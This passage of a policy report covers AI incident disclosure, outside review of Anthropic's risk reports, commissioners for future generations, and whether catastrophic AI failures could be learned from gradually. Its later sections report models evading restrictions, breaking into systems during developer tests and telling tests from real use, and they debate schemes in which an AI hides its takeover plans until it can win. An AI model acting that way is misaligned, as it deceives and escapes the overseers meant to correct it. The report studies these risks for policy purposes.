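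The inquiry could also discourage companies from disclosing incidents, because investigators may use what they publish to build a case. Pilots get protection in return for their reports, but the companies may not deserve the same, because their models broke into real systems and the aviation scheme doesn't cover accidents either. Another solution is to require reporting by law. In October a federal task force co-chaired by the head of the FTC announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix the cause. Such a rule makes it risky for a company to stay silent about an incident it knows of, but gives it no reason to search 481 million transcripts for others.

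### Can outside reviewers tell who is careful?

An outside review of a company's precautions could give the public better evidence than a clean record. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, in which they pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR, using only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

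Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

That reason matters more than the verdict for Anthropic's reputation. A careless company with equally limited models would also pose a low risk, so someone who hears only that METR agreed with Anthropic learns almost nothing about how careful Anthropic is. The reassurance will also stop applying as models improve.

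One argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones, resembles the shuttle managers' reasoning. Unlike those managers, Anthropic also relies on tests of the new models, and it lists the possibility of sudden changes in larger models as a limitation.

Reviewers also find it hard to avoid such reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the danger of AI automating research. It found that the evidence did not support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field.

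The public also sees less than the reviewers do. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR later got much fuller access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment.

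Even so, outside review can reveal a problem before an accident happens. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Customers and legislators could hold that against the company before anyone is harmed.

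A reviewer may not be free to criticise the company it reviews. Amodei has compared resident AI evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR's published criticisms suggest that its reviews are not simply a favour to the company. But Gyges is right about access. Unless the law prevents it, an AI company can send evaluators away because it dislikes their findings, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors.

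The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron came to light, which gave other auditors a reason to be careful. If a reviewer wrongly called an extinction risk low and the disaster then happened, nobody would be left to expose the mistake, so someone else would have to find it in the evidence beforehand. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants reviewers to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check their judgment and rival companies can copy what works.

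## What have commissioners for future generations achieved?

Most of the people who would lose from human extinction have not been born, so they cannot vote or sue. Several countries have therefore appointed a commissioner for future generations, a public official whose job is to speak for people who are not yet born or are too young to vote.

What a commissioner can achieve depends largely on the office's powers. Nearly all commissioners can comment on the government's plans. Those with a right to demand documents can also find out what ministers know. If they can delay a bill, ministers have a reason to bargain with them, and if they can go to court, a judge may overturn a decision they oppose. A veto would be stronger still, but none of the bodies in the table can veto a law. The table uses figures from Rose and Hoffmann's (2026) comparison of five countries' experience in *Democratic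 Governance for the Future*.

| Body | Strongest power | Annual budget and staff | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner, 2001–2006 | Taking time to study a bill, which delayed it | 2 million shekels (about €400,000), up to 4 staff | Vacant from 2006, abolished in 2010 |
| Hungary's ombudsman, from 2008 | Suspending official decisions that harmed the environment | 160 million forints (under €1 million), 35 staff | Lost its independence in the 2011 reform |
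| Malta's Guardian of Future Generations, from 2012 | Requesting information from the government | €70,000, one secretary | First members resigned in 2015, new ones since 2016 |
| Wales's commissioner, from 2016 | Making public bodies answer recommendations in public | £1.6 million, 27 staff | Still at work |
| Finland's Committee for the Future, from 1993 | Proposing resolutions that bind the government if Parliament passes them | €70,000 for research, 4 officials | Permanent since 2000 |

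### Israel's power to keep parliament waiting

In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a commissioner with the right to see almost every bill. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, held the post for its only term. When he thought a bill mattered to future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him and give him time to prepare an opinion. Shoham could decide how much time he needed, which gave him leverage over a government that had to pass a budget by a deadline.

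He seldom used this power openly. While the Knesset was considering a law to bring disabled children into ordinary schools, he privately threatened government representatives with a delay, and the law passed quickly. He also worked on pensions, air pollution and protecting the coast. By Rose and Hoffmann's count, his office launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded. That is a lot for a staff of four, though some of those changes might have happened anyway.

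When Shoham's term ended in 2006, nobody replaced him, although the law required it. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), members of the Knesset objected to the cost and to how much authority the Commission had to interfere in their work. One complained that it was "depriving us of our role". The budget was tiny, so the interference was probably the more important reason. Smith's *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations* (2019) quotes Shoham: "The more the Commission's voice was heard, the more the criticism increased." He avoided using his power to delay partly because a simple majority could change the law that had created his job.

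### Hungary's ombudsman loses his independence

Hungary created its ombudsman after a long campaign by an environmental group, Védegylet ("Protect the Future"). Parliament narrowed the job mainly to the environment, then passed the law almost unanimously in 2007. In May 2008 it elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer. He could investigate citizens' complaints, demand confidential information from companies and have judges review existing laws.

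In its first 18 months, Fülöp's office handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations. It stopped a planning change in one district of Budapest that would have covered more land with buildings and roads and increased pollution. He could also suspend official decisions, but Smith reports that he never did. His staff was too small to defend a suspension, and he thought it would make him part of the government he was supposed to oversee.

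Fülöp had better legal protection than Shoham, since only a two-thirds majority could remove him. But in 2010 Viktor Orbán's coalition won a two-thirds majority, and its new constitution placed the ombudsman under a general human rights commissioner. He could no longer investigate or publish an opinion without that commissioner's agreement. Fülöp, who had also clashed with a wealthy government supporter, resigned in 2012.

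The office might have disappeared completely. In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), Fülöp says that hundreds of charities and campaign groups, along with religious organisations and some political forces, helped to save the deputy's post that remains. Smith says instead that the government came to see protecting the environment for future Hungarians as a nationalist cause. On either account, it helped that living people cared about the office.

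Future generations' inability to vote does not fully explain the demotion, however. AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*, on the website of Hungary's human rights commissioner, describes how the same reform merged several independent ombudsmen into one office. One of them had represented national minorities, who could vote.

### Wales and the motorway

The Welsh law relies more on persuasion. The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 now requires 56 public bodies to set long-term objectives and take reasonable steps to meet them. The commissioner monitors their progress and makes recommendations, and a body that rejects a recommendation must publish its reasons. People can therefore judge a hospital board by whether it has planned ahead, without waiting to see what goes wrong.

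The best-known test of the Act was a relief road that the Welsh Government had long planned to build south of Newport to ease congestion on the M4 motorway. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued against it. Mark Drakeford, then first minister, cancelled the road in 2019. Black (2026), *A U-turn too far*, reproduces a news report that he did so because of its cost and its effect on the environment. Howe and the Act may have influenced him, but the cost alone could have been reason enough.

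Seven years later, in October 2026, a new government led by Plaid Cymru announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*, 2026). It had ruled out the original route, but the options could still include a new motorway, according to a BBC report quoted in Ames's *In search of the least best solution* (2026). It had also ruled out tolls, although they might reduce traffic without a new road.

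Howe's successor, Derek Walker, urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). Two weeks later, Drakeford's own party, Labour, called for work on a relief road to begin (Groves 2026, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road*). Drivers stuck in Newport's traffic can complain every day and can vote, so a commissioner has to win the same argument again with each new government.

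Official reviews of the Act have been mixed. The Auditor General for Wales concluded in 2025 that it was "changing conversations" and influencing long-term planning, but "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". A later inquiry by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found that progress had been too slow and that few citizens had heard of the Act (*Fit for the Future?*, 2026). One think tank warned the committee about "future-generations washing", in which organisations use the Act's language while working against its aims. The government had also rejected a recommendation from the Auditor General about encouraging and protecting spending on prevention.

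The commissioner has about £1 to spend for every £19,000 in the public sector he is supposed to guide. An accounting problem prevents him from carrying money over to the next year to pay for formal reviews. The committee wants the Senedd to appoint and fund the commissioner, instead of the government, which does both now. It also asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court.

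Nobody knows how much worse Welsh decisions would have been without the Act. Howe herself was among the witnesses who told the committee that it is hard to prove what caused a particular decision. The commissioner's office mostly counts its own activity. It reports that all 2,400 people who attended its training sessions and events in one year improved their knowledge, but not whether they then made better decisions.

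### Finland's committee and the international promises

In Finland, elected politicians do this work themselves, through parliament's 17-member Committee for the Future. The committee began in 1993, when the collapse of the Soviet Union had helped push the Finnish economy into crisis. Once each parliamentary term, the government publishes a report on the future, and the committee writes a reply. The committee also chooses technologies to study, and has reported on nanotechnology, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence.

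The committee's proposals bind the government if Parliament adopts them, but it works by consensus and seldom proposes anything specific enough to trouble ministers. Rose and Hoffmann describe its influence on laws as indirect and weak. It may matter more as training for politicians, since two of its long-serving members later became prime minister.

International bodies have mostly made promises. The United Nations' *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013) examined how governments could take more account of people not yet born. In September 2024, member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which Walker's office helped shape. The declaration is not legally binding, and member states do not plan to review progress until the General Assembly session that begins in 2028.

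The declaration is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement in which governments acknowledge "rising catastrophic and existential risks". Boyd and Wilson point out in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (2025) that the pact lacks developed mechanisms for addressing these risks.

In December 2024 Glenn Micallef became the first European commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness, alongside youth, culture and sport. The Commission's president asked him to draw up a strategy for intergenerational fairness. By August 2026, Rose and Hoffmann credited the post with raising the profile of long-term responsibility, a modest result given that the Commission drafts laws for 27 countries.

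### Has any of them worked on extinction?

These bodies have worked mainly on the environment, health, education and planning. In the *Future Generations Report 2025*, Walker, the commissioner for Wales, asks politicians how they will restore nature, cut carbon emissions, reduce poverty and inequality, prevent ill health, fix the food system and protect culture. Malta's Guardian is currently focusing on cities, and its one specific project is to create healthy and playful public spaces. Cutting emissions may slightly reduce the risk of extreme warming, but none of these bodies seems to have made human survival a priority.

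Some have come closer to addressing extinction risks. Finland's committee has studied technologies that some experts consider dangerous to humanity. The Finnish government's scenarios for 2045 include "A Crumbling World", but people survive in that scenario. The *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), from the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, has a chapter on AI, and Walker, the commissioner, has called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales. Developers can build data centres elsewhere, so the pause would hardly affect any extinction risk from AI.

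The offices' legal powers are part of the explanation. Israel's law excluded defence and foreign affairs, and therefore nuclear war, from its commission's remit. Yet the Knesset Commission for Future Generations argued in an introductory paper that a country facing questions about "its very survival" needed such a body even more than others. The Welsh commissioner oversees public bodies in a country with no army or foreign policy of its own.

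Another part is how the offices choose their work. Fülöp told Smith that he received more than 200 substantial complaints a year, so "there was no need to invent new problems". Relying on complaints kept him close to the public, but it also meant that he learned about dangers from people already affected by them, so he would not hear about a catastrophe that had never happened.

The idea of sustainable development may also steer attention away from extinction. The Welsh and Maltese laws use a 1987 definition, under which the present generation should meet its needs without making future generations less able to meet theirs. An official applying that definition naturally asks how well future people will live and assumes that they will exist. The Welsh annual report opens with a message from an imaginary ten-year-old in 2050, who thanks today's public servants for clean air.

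Such an office could also be designed differently. In *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018) studied earlier examples as a response to existential and catastrophic risks. They recommended that every British government bill include a statement of its long-term risks, and that Parliament eventually create a select committee on future generations. A commissioner with a duty to report on the chance of human extinction could start work now, but would still need ministers to take the reports seriously.

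### An office with few friends

Smith argues that these offices are easy to abolish because the people they represent cannot defend them. He quotes the political scientist Jonathan Boston, who warned that such a body will have "few friends and defenders" and is "bound to generate enemies". A company that loses a contract because of the commissioner knows whom to blame, while the people who benefit may not be born for decades. If the commissioner helps to prevent extinction, nobody will be able to prove it.

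Commissioners therefore face the original problem, because politicians can dismiss a spokesman for people who have no votes as easily as they can neglect the people themselves. A drug regulator can at least hope that patients will defend it, and the families of those killed on Flight 3407 defended the rule on pilots' flight hours.

A weak office may escape abolition but struggle to do its job. The first members of Malta's Guardian resigned together in 2015 because they had too little money to carry out their duties. The two offices in the table with the strongest powers lost them, while the three weaker bodies survive. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and Orbán's government was weakening many institutions at once. But Shoham and Fülöp both avoided using their strongest powers, and Shoham did so because he saw the danger in using them. If Wales lets its commissioner go to court,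 that will soon test whether a stronger office can last.

People alive today judge a commissioner's work, which gives him a personal incentive to please them. Present-day politicians can reappoint him, promote him or criticise him in the newspapers, but future people cannot. A long term of office reduces this pressure. The Welsh commissioner serves for seven years, longer than any single Senedd, so he need not please the same ministers throughout. However, he still depends on the government for money every year.

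### Making officials write the danger down

Instead of appointing a spokesman, a government could require all its departments to consider catastrophes. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposed three ways for the American government to do this. The first was to amend Circular A-4, the White House guidance on how agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of a new regulation. The second was to adopt a set of principles under which agencies would keep a register of extreme risks and would not ignore a risk just because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. The third was an executive order requiring each relevant agency to report every year on such risks, with experts' estimates and proposals for reducing them.

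A threshold for ignoring small risks can change whether a safety rule passes. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and lowers the annual chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Using Posner's figure of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction, the rule is worth $6 billion a year and should pass. An agency that treats every risk below 1 in 10,000 as zero would reject it. But if the rule lowers the chance by only 1 in a million, it is worth $600 million a year and should fail.

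Nobody can measure such small differences, so some economists conclude that officials should not put numbers on catastrophes. Alasdair Phillips-Robins replies that officials can't avoid judging the risk. Someone at a crossing may refuse to estimate the chance of an accident, but must still cross or wait. Likewise, an agency that does nothing about a risk is acting as though the risk were small.

He also rejects the precautionary principle, under which governments should act aggressively against extreme threats even if nobody knows how likely they are. He thinks it gives officials too little guidance. For instance, banning a new technology might prevent one catastrophe but block the defence against another. He wants agencies to calculate costs and benefits and also explain their reasoning in words, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can produce almost any result.

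A written analysis would give legislators and journalists something to criticise before a disaster, but a new administration can easily change the instructions for writing it. The Biden administration's 2023 revision of Circular A-4 gave distant benefits more weight. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to restore the 2003 version.

A law can make risk reports more durable. In 2022 Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic and existential risks. The research organisation RAND published the resulting report in 2024, covering nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and AI. This narrow legal duty produced a kind of analysis that commissioners with broad mandates have not produced.

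New Zealand's experience shows that a general duty to look ahead does not ensure that governments consider global catastrophes. Its government departments must publish a "long-term insights briefing" at least once every three years, on a subject they choose. In August 2025 the prime minister's department released a draft about resilience to hazards. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson praise the draft for putting prevention ahead of emergency response, but criticise it for concentrating on familiar local hazards. The draft left out nuclear war, engineered pandemics and huge volcanic eruptions abroad.

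Familiar hazards are easier to include because their victims can remind officials about them. Boyd and Wilson suggest a parliamentary commissioner for catastrophic risk to hold the government to account. The role would give one person a reason to notice what the departments had omitted. But the commissioner would have even fewer natural supporters than Shoham, who could at least point to cleaner air and better schools.

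### Who elected the commissioner?

Critics object that nobody elected these commissioners. Shoham recalled people asking him more than once what gave him the right to speak for those not yet born. Some religious members of the Knesset worried that he would attribute his own secular outlook to future Israelis.

Smith answers the charge that commissioners are above democracy by pointing out that elected legislatures create these offices, just as they create auditors and ombudsmen, and can abolish them. This is a good answer, but the power to abolish an office is also what ended Shoham's job. Constitutional protection would make an office safer, but it would also strengthen the charge that commissioners are above democracy.

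A commissioner might also misjudge what future people will want. They will disagree, as people do now, and a policy may help some at the expense of others. Shoham tried to avoid this problem by promising to leave future generations as many choices as possible. But as Smith points out, somebody still has to decide which choices matter most. Anja Karnein, a political philosopher, would appoint several commissioners, perhaps one for the near future and others for more distant periods.

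This second objection is weaker when the danger is extinction. A commissioner can oppose human extinction by assuming only that the people of 2100 would want to be alive, but would need to know far more about them to say whether they would want a motorway around Newport. The commissioner would still have to judge how likely the catastrophe is and how much people should give up to prevent it. Exaggerating the danger of a useful technology would harm future generations too.

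Smith's own remedy is to involve the public through citizens' assemblies and similar bodies, in which people chosen at random study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. In Denmark, for example, panels of citizens have examined emerging technologies. Smith argues that people think differently when they have time and are asked to consider the long term, even though voters' impatience is supposed to be part of the problem. An assembly could also give a commissioner the public support that Shoham lacked.

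Another advantage of assemblies for extinction risks is that their members, unlike the officials in Benoît and Dubra's model, have no election to lose if a warning does not come true. But members depend on experts to estimate the risk, and after an assembly ends, nobody has to carry out its recommendations.

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill go further, proposing assemblies to represent future people, research institutes inside government, and published assessments of how new laws would affect posterity. Their most ambitious proposal is a chamber of the legislature devoted to future generations. A chamber that could block laws would have more power than any office in the table, but today's politicians would have to create it and then tolerate its decisions.

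The political philosopher Simon Caney relies more on ordinary political rivalry. His *Political Institutions for the Future* (2016) proposes requiring each government to publish a long-term plan and defend it in parliament on a set day every year. A parliamentary committee and an independent council would examine the plan. Opposition politicians want the government's jobs, so they would have a selfish reason to look for dangers the plan left out. They would probably not look very hard unless they thought voters cared.

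## Could frontier AI's worst failures be learned from by trial and error?

Warnings from commissioners and opposition politicians matter most for dangers that voters cannot learn about from experience. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) already causes harms that people survive and complain about, such as bad legal advice and computer break-ins. Some researchers think it could also kill everyone. Whether the argument about unsurvivable catastrophes applies to AI depends partly on whether people can learn from the small failures how to prevent the large one.

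### The single-attempt argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people will get only one chance to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with its developers' intentions. A supplement on the book's website, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, explains the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

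1. If developers keep making AI more capable, they will eventually build a system, or a group of systems, that could kill everyone if it tried.
2. Before that point, people can survive a failure of alignment and correct it. After it, they cannot.
3. Developers can therefore test their methods safely only on systems too weak to kill everyone.
4. A system that could succeed differs from the weaker ones in ways that affect its behaviour, and nobody understands AI well enough to predict how.
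5. Methods that passed every test may therefore fail when they are first needed, and nobody would survive to improve them.

Critics mostly dispute the fourth step. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it by imagining that people are considering making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of their country. They could test him first as mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job, so he has every reason to behave. Developers could similarly try to trick a weak AI into believing it could take over, but an AI that falls for the trick is not the one they need to worry about.

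In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares the problem to launching a space probe. NASA launched Mars Observer in 1992 and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but it could not reproduce those eleven months on Earth. Yudkowsky adds that AI developers understand their models far less than NASA understood space.

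He does not find the prospect of gradual progress reassuring. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, using the lessons of the First World War. In 1940 German troops came through the Ardennes forest, which French commanders had expected to delay an invader for at least three days. The Germans crossed the border one battalion after another, but France had no time to study the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the rest arrived.

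### A final failure need not be a likely one

A failure that nobody could learn from might still be very improbable. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is betting their life that it contains no poison. They could not learn from being wrong, but they have no reason to worry. Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

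Suppose AI has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing extinction next year, and a 1-in-10 chance of disabling hospital computers and killing 1,000 people. The average death toll is 80,000 for the first danger and 100 for the second. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 10 billion instead, its average toll would be less than one, and the hospital danger would deserve more attention. In either case, people could learn only from the hospital disaster. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

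Carlsmith also doubts that any single AI must end up able to overpower everyone. He distinguishes that case from three others, in which several AIs plan a takeover together, many seek power at about the same time without a shared plan, or they do so separately over a long period. People would have the best chance of noticing and recovering in the last case, so he would try to keep power spread out and prevent AIs from coordinating. Yudkowsky replies that people who rely on AIs to police one another also get only one chance to make that arrangement work.

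### Learning from each release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, once expected AI to jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. It therefore treated its early systems with great caution, and initially held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one, see what goes wrong, and give society time to adjust. OpenAI admits that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive", and says it may restrict future systems to trusted users or controlled settings.

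Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, objected that this approach favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025). That standard would be dangerous for a failure with no survivors, because the conclusive evidence might be the failure itself.

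The best case for learning gradually comes from a debate under an online essay, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. One alignment researcher replies that there would be many generations of Bobs, not one. Bob would work as an intern, then as a manager, and perhaps as a real mayor before anyone let him run a country. To take everyone by surprise, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks it much more likely that people would see the failures growing larger. If disaster still came, the researcher argues, it would be because humanity "had many shots and missed them all".

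This is a serious reply, because deceiving people is a skill. In a comment quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, Sam Marks similarly argues that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to catch them and improve their methods.

Others answer that a capable AI planning a takeover would not reveal itself while it was sure to lose. If developers catch a model scheming and retrain it until the scheming stops, the model may have become trustworthy, or it may have learned not to think about a takeover until one is possible. Both versions would pass the same tests, so developers could confirm which one they had only by giving it a real opportunity to take over.

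Argument alone can't settle whether lessons from weak AI systems apply to strong ones. The systems obviously differ, but as one participant in the debate observes, a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. The differences matter only if they affect the particular behaviour of concern. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that lessons from current models are relevant to more powerful ones, and concludes that a safety method that shows no sign of working today probably won't work later either.

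### Would slow adoption give people time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods from using them in products, and both from the much slower process of organisations learning to use those products. Factories took nearly forty years to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

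Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations move slowly anyway. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand their road tests only as fast as safety allowed. Carelessness was also bad for business. Cruise, which took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. A tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate when its developer tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. These failures hurt people, but they were limited, and others could learn from them.

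Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar experience to expose misaligned AI. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with more power. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can catch it by looking inside a model and by using other AIs. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

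They mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the cause. Better protection for power grids and hospitals would help against both criminals and misaligned AI. Restrictions on who may build powerful AI, by contrast, could fail completely if someone stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Slow adoption would also give less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest if the danger arose inside an AI company. A hospital that took ten years to adopt AI, for example, would be no safer from a model that escaped from a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI's risks come mainly from deploying it, not from developing it, but several of the break-ins of 2026 happened during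 developers' own tests.

Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people do not always learn from harm. When a car crashes, investigators can usually find out why, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Social media's recommendation algorithms may have harmed many more people, but researchers still disagree about how much harm they did, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, but they leave out military AI.

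### When people survive but lose control

An AI catastrophe could also come gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes permanent collapse.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which is not meant as a forecast. Fabricated evidence has made sensible public debate almost impossible. Attackers use networks of hacked household devices against power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs. Surveillance is nearly universal, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to solve. All of them are more familiar than a superintelligence.

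Accumulating harms like these would weaken accountability while the voters were still alive. If people cannot tell real evidence from fake, they may not agree that a harm has happened. They will struggle to decide whom to blame if dozens of connected AI systems contributed to it. People who think they are under surveillance are less likely to organise a protest. Officials may also be unable to respond because they no longer understand the systems that run their departments.

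*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this last step might happen. In its scenario, governments concentrate on visible emergencies and hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation is slow. The experts who could have checked those decisions leave or move to emergency work. Eventually AI systems make the choices that matter, although people still vote and legislatures still pass budgets. The paper is speculative, and its computer simulations cannot show that this will happen. But its starting point is realistic, because governments already neglect prevention in favour of relief.

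Yudkowsky tells the story of NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars. Engineers could repair its software by radio, but in 1982 an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, including the one that would have fixed the antenna. A democracy that loses its free press, or its ability to overrule its machines, would be in a similar position.

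*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the future but may remain alive and even prosperous. Permanent disempowerment would end accountability as permanently as extinction would, but people might have years of warning, during which they could still vote, sue and switch the systems off. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about the slow damage AI could do to democracy, but think it unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

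### What the failures of 2026 can teach

These views differ mainly over whether survivable failures are enough like the worst one for people to learn about it from them, and whether people would have time to use what they learned. Events in 2026 offer some evidence on both points.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model designed to work alone for long periods had got around its restrictions during limited internal use, in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access and said it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

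This is what defenders of gradual release hope will happen. OpenAI found a problem while it was small, and the repair seems to have helped. But earlier models had usually given up when they met an obstacle, so testing them had not revealed what a more persistent model would do. Greater persistence led to a new kind of failure, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, and OpenAI could learn from it because the model did little damage.

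This repair also did not make OpenAI's models safe in general. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in the same month. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites two other failures: an incident in May involving RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Both came to light only after the Hugging Face break-in, and people outside a company cannot learn from a failure it has not disclosed.

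Tests may also be getting less informative. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

Cyberattacks by people using AI have risen since September 2026. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan warned in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk. They pointed out that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but also that the early internet survived a period when teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, fixing them faster and searching their own code with automated tools.

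The victims of a cyberattack usually survive and have a strong reason to improve their defences, so learning from attacks should work here if somebody pays for the improvements. Kapoor and Narayanan thought governments had done too little to build resilience. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and many local organisations to cooperate, whereas restricting a few AI companies is simpler and more satisfying. Members of Congress called for better coordination on cyber risks, but only in a non-binding letter. Companies had started programmes to help defenders, which Kapoor and Narayanan considered important but insufficient.

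However, these attacks have limited value as a warning about misaligned AI, because a person chooses the target and the AI helps. By studying a hundred such attacks, a hospital could learn how to protect its computers, but not whether an AI would turn against its own developers once it could win. The break-ins during companies' tests are more relevant, because nobody had asked the models to attack those organisations. Even so, the models were pursuing tasks people had given them, and there is no evidence that they were waiting for a chance to seize power.

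Lawmakers could learn the right lesson from an AI accident and still act too late. Congress took almost eighteen months after the crash of Flight 3407 to pass a new aviation safety law, and airliners changed very little in that time. A participant in the debate about Bob estimated that the length of task AI can complete was roughly quadrupling each year. At that rate, a law passed equally quickly after an AI accident would apply to systems that could complete tasks seven or eight times as long as the system that caused the accident could. The Institute for Law & AI argues that governments cannot wait until transformative AI exists to start developing the ability to oversee it, because doing so will take years.

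### Which AI harms can people learn from?

The table sorts possible harms by who would be left to respond.

| Harm | Who could respond afterwards? | Would ordinary feedback work? |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car crashes | Victims, customers and courts | Yes. Investigators can usually trace the cause. |
| Recommendation algorithms damage public debate | Nearly everyone | Weakly. Nobody can easily prove the cause. |
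| Criminals use AI to attack a power grid | Victims and the rest of the country | Yes, if somebody pays for better defences. |
| Terrorists use AI to start a pandemic | Probably most of the world's people | Yes, but only after enormous loss of life. |
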